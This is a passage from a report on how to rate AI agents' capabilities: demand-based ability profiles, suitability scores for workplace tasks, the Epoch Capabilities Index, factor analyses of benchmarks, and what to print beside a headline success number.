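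The ratings can explain results that look odd when a benchmark has only a general label such as "reasoning". DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model, answers 61.8% of questions correctly on OlymMATH Easy, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions. GPQA demands less reasoning but a lot of knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. A buyer who took both scores as measures of reasoning would wrongly blame the model's reasoning for its lower score on GPQA.

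### Predicting success on unseen tasks

Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It uses a question's demand levels and guessability score to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly.

They evaluated the predictor using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong are picked at random, the AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the higher probability of success to the one it got right. Guessing scores 0.5. They also measured calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

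| Questions used for the test | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of each question did about as well on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average score would give an AUROC of only 0.5, because every question would get the same probability.

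An AUROC of 0.75 is a useful result for a benchmark the predictor has never seen, though the predictor still puts one pair in four in the wrong order. The result is better evidence for the demand ratings than for the ability ratings, because the random forest learned directly from each model's successes and failures and didn't use the 18 abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also uses the demand ratings alone to predict the risk of a wrong answer before a model responds.

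The new benchmarks were also fairly similar to the old ones. Zhou and colleagues chose only questions with a clear right answer and left out any that required long written answers. So the result applies to unseen questions of that type, and a job such as claiming travel expenses through three websites is much further from the training data.

### From benchmark questions to eight abilities

Prunty and colleagues, three of whom also worked on ADeLe, adapted the method to find out which workplace tasks suit an AI system. They drew up their own list of 18 abilities, including several kinds of memory, planning, spatial reasoning, language and empathy. Employers take most of these abilities for granted in any adult applicant, but the researchers chose them because an AI system may lack them.

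Each ability has a rubric with levels from 0 to 5. For theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe and want), solving a Sudoku alone is level 0, and recognising that someone who hits a coconut with a rock wants the food inside is level 1.

Prunty and colleagues collected questions from 22 benchmarks and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, separately rate the demands of each question. They dropped two abilities for which the models' ratings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.09 and −0.03. One was attention and inhibitory control, and the other was prospective memory, which is remembering to do what one had planned. For the other 16 abilities, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, and the researchers averaged the two models' ratings. After they removed questions with invalid ratings, 19,535 were left.

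Many of the 16 demands still rose and fell together. If every question that demands planning also demands mental simulation to the same degree, test results cannot show which of the two a model lacks. The researchers therefore merged abilities with similar patterns of demand, leaving eight.

| Ability | What it covers | Questions that demand it | Average estimate for six AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
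| Semantic memory | Remembering facts | 99% | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | Theory of mind, emotion and empathy | 42% | 4.1 |
| Language | Communicating in words | 100% | 4.0 |
| Information integration and control | Working memory, flexibility, metacognition, pattern recognition | 100% | 3.7 |
| Episodic memory | Remembering events | 50% | 3.2 |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning, learned procedures, mental simulation, spatial reasoning | 94% | 2.0 |
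| Instrumental reasoning | Cause and effect, and what things can be used for | 92% | 1.2 |
| Object permanence | Knowing that things out of sight still exist and matter | 36% | 0.3 |

The estimates come from *measurement layouts*, a type of Bayesian item-response model that Burden and colleagues had developed earlier. An item-response model estimates a test-taker's ability from which questions it gets right and how hard those questions are. Many such models infer difficulty from the results of a large group of test-takers, but a measurement layout uses the demand ratings. Because the model is Bayesian, it starts with a wide range of plausible values for each ability and narrows that range as results come in. If few questions provide information about an ability, its range stays wide.

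For each ability that a question demands, the model calculates a margin,

m = c − D,

where c is the system's ability and D is the question's demand level. It combines the margins into one number, adds a constant α that is the same for every question, and converts the total z into a probability of success, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

### When a strength can make up for a weakness

The prediction depends heavily on how the model combines the margins. Suppose handling a disputed invoice demands language, to write to the supplier, and instrumental reasoning, to work out who made the mistake. The accounts agent has a margin of +2 in language and −1.5 in reasoning, and α is zero.

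Averaging the margins gives 0.25, or a 56% chance of success. This assumes that strong abilities can fully compensate for weak ones, so a well-written letter can make up for not knowing who was at fault. If reasoning is instead a strict *bottleneck*, a weak ability that limits success however strong the others are, only the lowest margin counts. That margin is −1.5, which gives an 18% chance of success.

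Prunty and colleagues use a rule that can fall anywhere between these two, called a soft minimum:

z = α − (1/τ) · log[(1/K) · Σ e^(−τm)]

The sum runs over the K abilities that the question demands. The temperature τ sets how much the weakest ability dominates. When τ is near zero, the rule becomes an average, and when it is very high, only the weakest ability counts. At τ = 1, the two terms for the invoice are e^(−2) = 0.14 and e^(1.5) = 4.48. Their average is 2.31, so z is −0.84 and the chance of success is 30%.

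With α at zero, e^(−m) is the odds of failing a task that demanded only that one ability, and at this temperature the soft minimum averages those odds. Failure is about 2.3 times as likely as success.

The choice of rule also affects which improvement looks worth making:

| Rule | Chance of success now | With two more levels of language | With two more levels of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 56% | 78% | 78% |
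| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 30% | 31% | 73% |
| Weakest link | 18% | 18% | 62% |

Under the soft minimum, better language adds almost nothing until the reasoning improves, whereas a developer using the average would expect the same gain from improving either one.

But the soft minimum has a drawback, because a single weakness lowers the prediction less when a task demands more abilities. If the dispute demanded four further abilities, each with a margin of +2, the prediction would rise from 30% to 54%, even though the agent would be no better at working out who made the mistake. The average question in the set demands about six of the eight abilities, so at τ = 1 a single weakness often counts for much less than in the two-ability example.

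### Testing whether the method can recover a known profile

Nobody knows the true abilities of a real AI system, so Prunty and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated agents whose abilities they had set. They generated each agent's answers to the questions, estimated its abilities from those answers, and compared the estimates with the true values.

When Prunty and colleagues averaged the margins, the mean correlation between true and estimated abilities was 0.79, and the correlation for the worst-estimated ability was 0.61. At τ = 1 these rose to 0.84 and 0.76. At τ = 2 the mean was 0.85, but the worst ability fell to 0.72. They therefore chose τ = 1 for how well it recovers simulated profiles, not for how well it matches real tasks. At every temperature, they generated and analysed the answers with the same rule. The test thus shows that the questions contain enough information to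 recover a profile if the model is right, but they acknowledge that it can't show whether real tasks follow the model.

The simulation also showed that one agent's results alone can't determine its overall level, because raising all eight abilities by one level and lowering α by one leaves every prediction unchanged. The estimated overall levels had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true ones when each agent had its own α, compared with 0.98 when all the agents shared one. The estimates of the profile's shape, meaning an agent's strengths and weaknesses relative to its own average, were equally accurate in both cases (0.92).

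Because α is shared, overall levels are comparable only between systems analysed together, and adding another system could shift them. ADeLe's ability ratings don't have this problem, since each depends only on one model's own results.

### What the six profiles show

The six AI systems were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini from OpenAI. They were generally strongest in semantic memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence. Prunty and colleagues describe the profiles as remarkably similar in shape. That seems to overstate the similarity, because the estimates for planning run from 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini to 4.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the next-best system at 2.37. A buyer would learn the most from the planning estimates, since GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro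 are almost equal in language (4.93 and 5.03).

It is safer to compare two systems on the same ability than to compare scores across abilities. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 in one ability is as demanding as level 4 in another. The difference between an average of 5.6 for semantic memory and 1.2 for instrumental reasoning may partly reflect how each rubric defines its levels.

### Matching abilities to jobs

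Ideally, evaluators would rate workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the benchmark questions, but most jobs have no suitable collection of tasks. Prunty and colleagues therefore asked employees which abilities mattered. After quality checks, they kept 410 of 539 questionnaires, from people in six job domains, including warehouse work and customer service. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, chose the five abilities the robot would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities.

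Planning, language and three types of memory (semantic, working and procedural) got the most points for nearly every activity. The activities differed in the less important abilities. For example, social cognition got more points for work with people.

The suitability score for an activity is the average of a system's abilities, weighted by these points. By default it is a geometric mean, which is the same as an ordinary weighted average on the logarithmic scale used for the profiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, with scores of about 4.1 to 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash came second, with 3.3 to 4.1. The other four systems had overlapping scores between 1.7 and 3.4. GPT-4o-mini scored highest of these four for building rapport, because of its abilities in language and social cognition.

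Which system ranks first hardly depends on how much the score lets strengths offset weaknesses. When Prunty and colleagues varied this assumption widely, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first in 17 activities and lost first place in administrative work only when strengths could offset weaknesses the most. The lower ranks are less certain. For a typical activity, only about six of the 15 pairs of systems had 95% intervals that didn't overlap. So for someone choosing among these six systems, rating eight abilities and 18 activities mostly produces a single ranking.

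Suitability is a comparative score, not a probability of success. The weights record how important an ability is to a job, but not the level the job requires. For example, an employee may consider language essential to a job that needs only simple sentences. In an invented activity with 60% of the weight on language and 40% on planning, GPT-4o-mini would score 2.97 and o4-mini 2.39, even though GPT-4o-mini's planning is rated at 0.03 and o4-mini's at 1.63. If the activity needed even modest planning, GPT-4o-mini could be more likely to fail despite its higher score.

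A high suitability score doesn't always mean that a system can do the activity, as the results for "tool use" show. The questionnaire defines tool use as using physical tools, machines or one's hands. Across all jobs, it has the lowest average suitability of the 18 activities, at 2.43. But in customer service, marketing and human resources it has the highest, at 3.76, ahead of listening and communicating. The systems are language models tested on text, so none of them can use physical tools. Perhaps few people in those jobs chose the activity, and their points happened to go to abilities in which the models are strong. Prunty and colleagues present the scores as a way to find tasks worth piloting, but a manager would first have to rule out cases like this one.

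### Two other ability profiles

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities, each worth 10% of a total score. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical analysis of human test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
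|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile is easy to read and clearly shows that GPT-5 cannot store new long-term memories. Whether that matters depends on the job. An agent that handles each invoice separately may not need to remember last week, but one that deals with the same supplier for months probably does. In the total of 57%, strengths in other abilities completely offset the zero for memory storage, as they do when a model averages margins.

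Each percentage is the amount one ability adds to a model's total score, up to a maximum of 10%. It isn't a level that an evaluator can compare with a task's demands, so the profile can't predict success the way ADeLe is meant to. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that it can, and they state that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They are nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, social interaction and problem solving, with human-level ability at the top. The levels describe the progress of AI as a whole, which is useful to a government planning its education policy, but a buyer choosing between two agents needs a rating for each. However, Prunty and colleagues report that their list of abilities overlaps substantially with the OECD's and with the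 taxonomy in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*.

### Whether machines have these abilities

The abilities in all these profiles come largely from the study of human minds. In people, it makes sense to treat "working memory" as one ability because those who do well on one test of it tend to do well on others. Language models might not show the same pattern. Even the people who developed the method disagree about which names apply to AI systems. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very informative, but Prunty and colleagues include working memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues include both.

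ADeLe uses abilities chosen in advance rather than derived from test results. The *ADELE technical blog* explains the assumption that a moderate number of basic abilities may exist to different degrees in humans, animals and machines. ADeLe's predictions for unseen benchmarks give this assumption some support, since arbitrary scales would probably not have worked as well. But a scale can help predict failure without corresponding to a separate ability inside the model.

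A machine may also do the same task differently from a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and learned procedures, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. The employees' answers about what their work requires may therefore give weight to abilities that an AI system doesn't need. Only comparing those answers with how systems perform in actual use could show whether they do.

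### Demand ratings from language models

Using language models to rate the difficulty of questions that test language models seems circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rating model only applies rubrics written by people and isn't the system under test. This defence is reasonable in principle, but Gemini 3 Flash was both one of the two raters and one of the six systems tested. Averaging its ratings with GPT-4o's reduces any bias but doesn't remove it.

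ADeLe compares GPT-4o's ratings directly with people's. Five of its authors rated 900 questions, with three people rating each one, and discussed large disagreements until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 against theirs on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good agreement. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the index measures how close the ratings are, and close ratings can still be uncorrelated. For the two abilities that Prunty and colleagues dropped, the two models' ratings were within one level of each other on about 80% of questions but had almost no correlation. ADeLe reduced this risk by including questions from every level.

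The meaning of the levels is also uncertain. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues assume that about one person in ten can answer a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question and one in 1,000 a level-4 question. But they suggest that the Sally–Anne test, which most children can pass by about the age of five, may be level 4 for social reasoning. To pass, a child has to understand that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. They say that the levels have yet to be properly calibrated against human results.

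### Demands that occur together

Merging 16 abilities into eight didn't fully separate them. The six systems correctly answered 59% of the questions that demand semantic memory and 57% of those that demand instrumental reasoning. These rates are close because the questions are mostly the same, but the estimated abilities are more than four levels apart. The gap in estimated ability must come from how success changes as each demand rises, and from the model's assumptions about how abilities combine.

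The estimates therefore depend on one another. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest correlation between two ability estimates had a magnitude of 0.88, which makes it hard to tell how much each ability contributes to a failure. Across the six systems, the eight estimates contained about as much information as five independent ones. Questions that demand a lot of one ability and little of the others would help more than additional questions like the existing ones, and Zhou and colleagues also call for them.

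### Short questions and long work

The most serious limitation for rating agents is that the data come from short text questions. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their question set covers too little visual perception, long-term planning and interactive use of software. No question reaches level 5 on any ability, and few reach level 4, so the results don't show how a system performs when demands are very high.

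An agent can also fail at a long task in a way that these eight abilities don't capture. Entering 200 simple invoices demands no more reasoning than entering one, but it gives the agent 200 chances to make a mistake. ADeLe partly accounts for this with a scale for the amount of material in a question. The eight abilities include nothing similar, so an evaluator who used them alone could rate the whole job as easy.

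The profiles describe language models by themselves, but an agent also has tools, stored notes and orchestration code, which can make up for a weak ability in the model. For example, a program that tracks everything happening in the background substitutes for object permanence, and clearly labelled tools reduce the need to work out what an object is for. An ability that limits the model may therefore not limit the agent. Evaluators could test this by running the complete agent on longer tasks rated for the abilities they demand, but they would first have to build such a set of tasks.

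## Combining uneven results into one number

Even when an evaluator reports results separately by task length, kind or required abilities, someone will usually ask for a single number. Researchers need one to plot several years of progress, and regulators need one to set a threshold above which extra rules apply. A buyer comparing two agents, each better in some task groups, still has to pick one. A single number is also easier to justify than critics of autonomy levels might expect, because language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others.

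### A study that needed a single scale

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how far the language models tested in academic papers lag behind the best models available. The papers tested different models on different tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and science, with no test common to all of them. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore compared models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest model available when the researchers ran their tests.

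Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about four points a year. By comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Release dates would have been a poor substitute for the index, since Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet came out on the same day but had clearly different abilities.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so the audit assumes researchers ran them 180 days before publication. Among the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

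### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch collects scores on benchmarks in five areas: coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing. It rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero. When it has several results for the same model and benchmark, for example at different reasoning settings, it keeps the highest. It then fits an item-response model with one capability for each model and one difficulty for each benchmark. A standard version is

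p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where p is the expected score, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It warns that "absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves", so only comparisons between models are informative.

The April 2026 data contain about 165 models and 1,470 scores, or roughly nine per model. The index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model X scores 73% and model Z scores 50% on a programming benchmark, while Z scores 73% and model Y scores 50% on a browser benchmark. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, X is one unit above Z and Z is one unit above Y, so X is two units above Y.

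The same calculation implies that X would score 88% on the browser benchmark, which nobody has run on X. If X is jagged, the true score could be far lower. The index in effect assumes that a model's untested abilities are in line with its tested ones.

Keeping a model's highest score on each benchmark also has a drawback. The best settings may differ between benchmarks, so the model's index value may not describe any configuration that a customer could run.

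The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set of benchmarks itself, under the same conditions for every model, and publishes the separate scores next to its combined Intelligence Index. This requires less guesswork than combining scattered results, but some scores are still missing. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the company's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Only 96 of the 548 configurations on the leaderboard, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study.

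Indices built in quite different ways largely agree. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote between two answers. For the 53 models with both an Arena rating and an ECI score, Gringras and Salahshoor found a correlation of 0.93 between the two.

Even so, indices can give different results for the same comparison. Gringras and Salahshoor also looked at papers that tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points on the ECI and zero on the Artificial Analysis index. They don't know why the second figure is zero. The index may have given both models the same score, or the audit may have matched both to the same entry.

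### One factor behind most of the differences

If models rank in nearly the same order on every benchmark, one number can replace many scores with little loss of information. Factor analysis measures that loss. Zhu standardised the 12 benchmarks so that each had an average of zero and a variance of 1 across models, for a total variance of 12. The weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance accounted for 9.53 of the 12, or 79.4%. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

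Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reported a similar general factor across 591 models, and later studies have found one too. Of these, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also used data from Artificial Analysis, while *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used other collections of scores. The main exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), which found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

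| Analysis | Data | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% (the other two explain 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 65.6% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | The WILD dataset | Almost 70% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
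| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

The percentages come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. A large first factor doesn't rule out others. In the WILD data, up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor fitted their data poorly and added a weaker second one. Zhu notes that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for counting them as on the data, and cites an analysis by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors.

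The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* comes from five benchmarks, including HumanEval, a programming test. Adding MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, would probably have lowered that figure, because its correlation with HumanEval was only 0.04.

Part of the general factor comes from differences in release date. Scores on different benchmarks rise together partly because newer language models are better at most things, just as schoolchildren with bigger feet know more words because they are older. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis with three factors, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall runs from −5 to +33 percentage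 points, so its size is very uncertain. Still, one number may be less useful to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month than to one choosing between models released years apart.

Zhu also tested how well one number predicts scores on a benchmark left out of it. The targets were four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tool use, including GDPval. A plain average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in scores on these four, and three factors explained 81%. Three of the 11 were of the same type as the targets, which makes prediction easier. Three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

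One number provides most of the information needed to predict which models will do better on a similar benchmark, and a few more numbers improve the prediction slightly.

### An index and a pass rate that agree

*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared an index with a plain success rate for 12 agents. In 47 of the benchmark's 48 tasks, an agent gets the software behind a published computer science paper, with the paper's contribution deleted. It has five hours to write a replacement that beats the original. The agent passes only if its replacement meets the target on every measure, such as speed and accuracy, in every final test case.

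Each agent tried each task once. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, and no other agent passed half. Mang and colleagues also calculated a FrontierCS Capabilities Index, adapted from the ECI. The index gives a failed run credit for the measures on which the run beat the original, and for coming close overall. The index and the pass rate rank the agents in almost the same order.

A reader who only wants the ranking could therefore use the simpler percentage. The two rankings agree partly because all 12 agents attempted the same 48 tasks, and the simplest item-response models always rank agents that take the same tests by how many they pass. An index adds more when agents have taken different tests, as with the ECI. The FrontierCS index also comes with uncertainty intervals, which show that the benchmark can distinguish only agents whose scores are far apart.

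The index itself shows a sign of uneven performance. On its scale, ten more points multiply an agent's odds of beating the original on any one measure by about 2.7. In the statistical model, each run can land above or below the agent's general strength, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If these deviations follow the assumed bell curve, the odds in roughly a third of runs are at least 7.7 times higher or lower than the agent's index suggests. Some of that difference is luck, and some may be a particular strength or weakness at the task, but the two can't be separated with only one run per task.

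The 58% also depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. The 48 tasks include 16 that no agent passed. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the other 32, or 88%. A developer who dropped the 16 as too hard could report 88% from the same runs.

The ranking also changes with the budget per run. Claude Opus 5.5 led the index at the largest budgets and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at the smallest, although DeepSeek's lead depends on how Mang and colleagues priced its output.

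### Why correlated results can still be uneven

Scores on different kinds of task can be highly correlated across models even when each model is much better at one kind than another. Suppose three models score 55%, 75% and 95% on programming tasks and 5%, 25% and 45% on browser tasks. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all of the variance, but every model scores 50 points lower on browser tasks.

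A factor analysis like Zhu's can't detect this 50-point gap. Standardising gives every benchmark the same average, which makes it possible to combine percentages with other kinds of score but also removes the gap. The analysis then describes only how models differ from one another, so a manager can't use it to find out how often an agent will succeed in booking a meeting room.

Zhu proposes two tests for developers who want to show that a new benchmark measures something distinct. The first is whether the benchmark forms a factor of its own after the effect of release date is removed. The second is whether several factors predict its scores better than one index does. Both are sensible tests of whether a benchmark adds information about how models differ. The browser tasks in the example would fail both, although they are the tasks for which a manager most needs a separate rating.

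Even a good prediction leaves a wide range of possible scores for a single model. When Zhu used the plain average to predict a left-out benchmark, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If the standard deviation across models is 20 percentage points, the error is about 9.5 points. A model with a predicted score of 75% could plausibly score from 56% to 94%, and its success in any one task group within the benchmark could be further from the prediction.

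The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes AI systems' performance as jagged because leading systems still fail at some tasks that seem simple.

### Two agents with the same average

Two new invented agents, A and B, illustrate the consequences across four task groups. Agent A succeeds at 95% of programming tasks, 95% of data analysis tasks, 90% of report-writing tasks and 20% of browser tasks. Agent B succeeds at 75% of the tasks in each group.

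Suppose an agent has to produce a monthly sales report. It must write a program that collects the figures, analyse them, write the report and upload it through a web page. In a second version of the job, a person does the upload. If success at each part is independent of the others, the agent's chance of completing either job is the product of its success rates on the parts it has to do.

| Way of summing up | Agent A | Agent B |
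|---|---|---|
| Average | 75% | 75% |
| Geometric mean | 63% | 75% |
| Lowest rate | 20% | 75% |
| Task groups that reach a success bar of 70% | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Task groups that reach a success bar of 80% | 3 of 4 | None |
| Chance of completing the whole job | 16% | 32% |
| Chance if a person does the upload | 81% | 42% |

The agents are equal on average. B is clearly better by the geometric mean or the lowest rate, and it is twice as likely to finish the whole job. But if a manager knows that A is bad at browser work and has someone spend a few minutes on the upload, A finishes almost twice as many reports as B. The manager could not tell from any of the first three numbers that this arrangement would help.

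Each row of the table depends on an assumption about the work. For the average, the assumption is that the four groups are separate jobs that come up equally often. A's average would be 86% if browser work made up 10% of the jobs and 64% if it made up 40%, while B's would be 75% for any mix of jobs.

An evaluator can also change the weights without meaning to. Suppose someone splits browser work into "forms" and "bookings", and A succeeds at 20% of each. A's average over the five groups is 64%. If they split programming into two groups instead, the same agent averages 79%. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to check how different weights for the five areas would affect their ECI gaps, but don't report the results.

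The geometric mean of an agent's success rates suits a job that requires one task from each group. With four groups, the chance of finishing the job is the geometric mean raised to the fourth power, so the agent with the higher geometric mean is more likely to finish. The geometric mean is zero if the agent fails every task in one group, even if that group has few tasks.

The lowest rate suits work where any weak ability is a bottleneck, but it is very sensitive to chance. If an evaluator tests B on 30 tasks in each of the four groups, the lowest of the four measured rates will be about 67% on average, even though B's true rate is 75% everywhere. With 20 groups, it will be about 60%. An agent tested in more groups therefore looks worse for no other reason. (The soft minimum used for ability margins is less extreme.)

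Changing only the required success rate can reverse the agents' ranking. B ranks higher at 70% and A at 80%, while neither qualifies for anything at 99%. A time horizon is also a single number that depends on the chosen success rate.

A profile doesn't remove every assumption either. The 32% for B depends on its successes at the four parts being independent. If B fails at all four parts of the same jobs and at none of the others, it completes 75% of them. If its failures always fall on different jobs, it completes none. A can't do better than 20%, because it needs the browser. An evaluator would have to run complete jobs to find out where B falls between 0% and 75%.

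### The same choice within a single task

The choice between an average and the lowest value also arises within a single task when success has several parts. A pass in FrontierCS 2 works like the lowest value, because a run fails if it misses the target on any one measure. Each run also gets a final score that combines the measures in a way that varies by task, and a strong result on one measure can often make up for a weak result on another. Mang and colleagues found that most runs with a higher final score than the original still missed at least one target.

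In one task, agents had to speed up a program that generates video. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every clip, and its picture quality was better on average. It failed because the quality was too low in two clips. Whether that result is fair depends on how the program will be used. A company that reviews every clip might accept the faster program and redo the bad ones.

A pass can also hide differences between agents. Three agents passed a task to design a circuit that schedules network traffic. Claude Opus 5.5 got the highest final score for the fastest design, although its circuit was the largest of the three by one measure of size. The score doesn't include size, which would matter to an engineer with limited space on a chip. Mang and colleagues recommend reporting such drawbacks next to the pass.

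### What an index flattens

Gringras and Salahshoor call the ECI the "least-bad option" for their purpose and list three kinds of model it may rank wrongly. A model specialised for programming may be much better at it than its overall score suggests. A model adapted for medicine, law or education will probably score low, because Epoch's five areas don't directly cover those fields. Older models may look weaker at reasoning than they are, because Epoch didn't retest all of them with comparable effort after adding reasoning settings to its tests.

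The first two hardly affect the audit, since only 11 of the 12,668 papers had a main model specialised for programming, and none had one adapted for any of the other fields. They matter more to a hospital or law firm choosing a specialised product. Gringras and Salahshoor advise against using the gap to predict how well a model will do a particular task.

An index also leaves out the test conditions. The audit starts from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and applies nine hypothetical changes for the worse, such as an older model, no reasoning mode and no tools. Together they reduce the score to 9.9%. This result is a warning and can't serve as an estimate, because only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on the benchmark, each of those also involves a different model, and the calculation assumes that the effects multiply independently.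 But small losses add up. If nine settings each reduce an agent's performance by 5%, 63% of it remains.

Papers rarely give readers enough detail to judge these effects. Among papers whose full text the audit could examine, 18.4% gave the date of their tests. Of those that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on, and only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools disclosed whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied. Yet about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model extracted the data and full text was available for only about a quarter of the papers, but the errors would have to be very large for full disclosure to be common.

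The audit proposes a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Three items are essential: the exact model version, whether the reasoning mode was on, and whether the paper claims to test the best available model or something more modest. Reporting all three takes about two sentences. Other items include access dates, tools, the software around the model, the prompting method and the number of runs. A separate specification of the checklist treats the model version and the date as essential, and Gringras and Salahshoor haven't reconciled the two lists. For an agent, it would be better to require the model version, the date, the reasoning mode and the paper's claim about which model it tests.

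### What to print beside a headline number

VERSIO-AI is meant for papers that test a model on a particular applied task, and none of its items asks for the weakest or untested task groups. A headline number for a general-purpose agent needs both, along with the details of the test. For agent A, a complete label might look like this:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Headline number | 75%, plain average |
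| Task mix | Programming, data analysis, report writing and browser work, 25% each, with 200 tasks per group |
| Success bar | 80%, reached in three of four groups |
| Weakest group | Browser work, 20% (95% interval about ±6 points) |
| Untested groups | Phone calls, negotiation, and any task that takes a person over two hours |
| Model version | The provider's exact identifier, with the reasoning setting |
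| Tools and limits | Web browser and code execution, no human help, one hour and $5 per task |
| Date of the tests | 1–5 October 2026 |

A buyer can use the task mix to recalculate the average for their own work if the label links to the rate for every group. The weakest group shows where a person may have to step in. If several groups fall below the bar, the label should list them all, because one of them may rank lowest only by chance.

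Untested groups of tasks are the easiest to leave out because they have no results to report. An evaluator can find them by comparing the test with a list of the work buyers are likely to assign. The label should mark these groups as untested and should not estimate their scores from the average.

The label should list the agent's tools and limits because the rating applies to the whole agent, not only the model. If a firm runs the same model without a browser, the 20% rate for browser work falls to zero. With a tenth of the budget, the other rates may fall too. The label also needs the test date, even if it gives the exact version, because the websites the agent used may have changed since the test.

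## Checking ratings against real work

Test results are useful to a manager only if they predict how an agent will do on real jobs. Without them, managers have to judge for themselves what an agent can and can't do, and a well-known experiment suggests that this judgment can be badly wrong.

### People's own judgement

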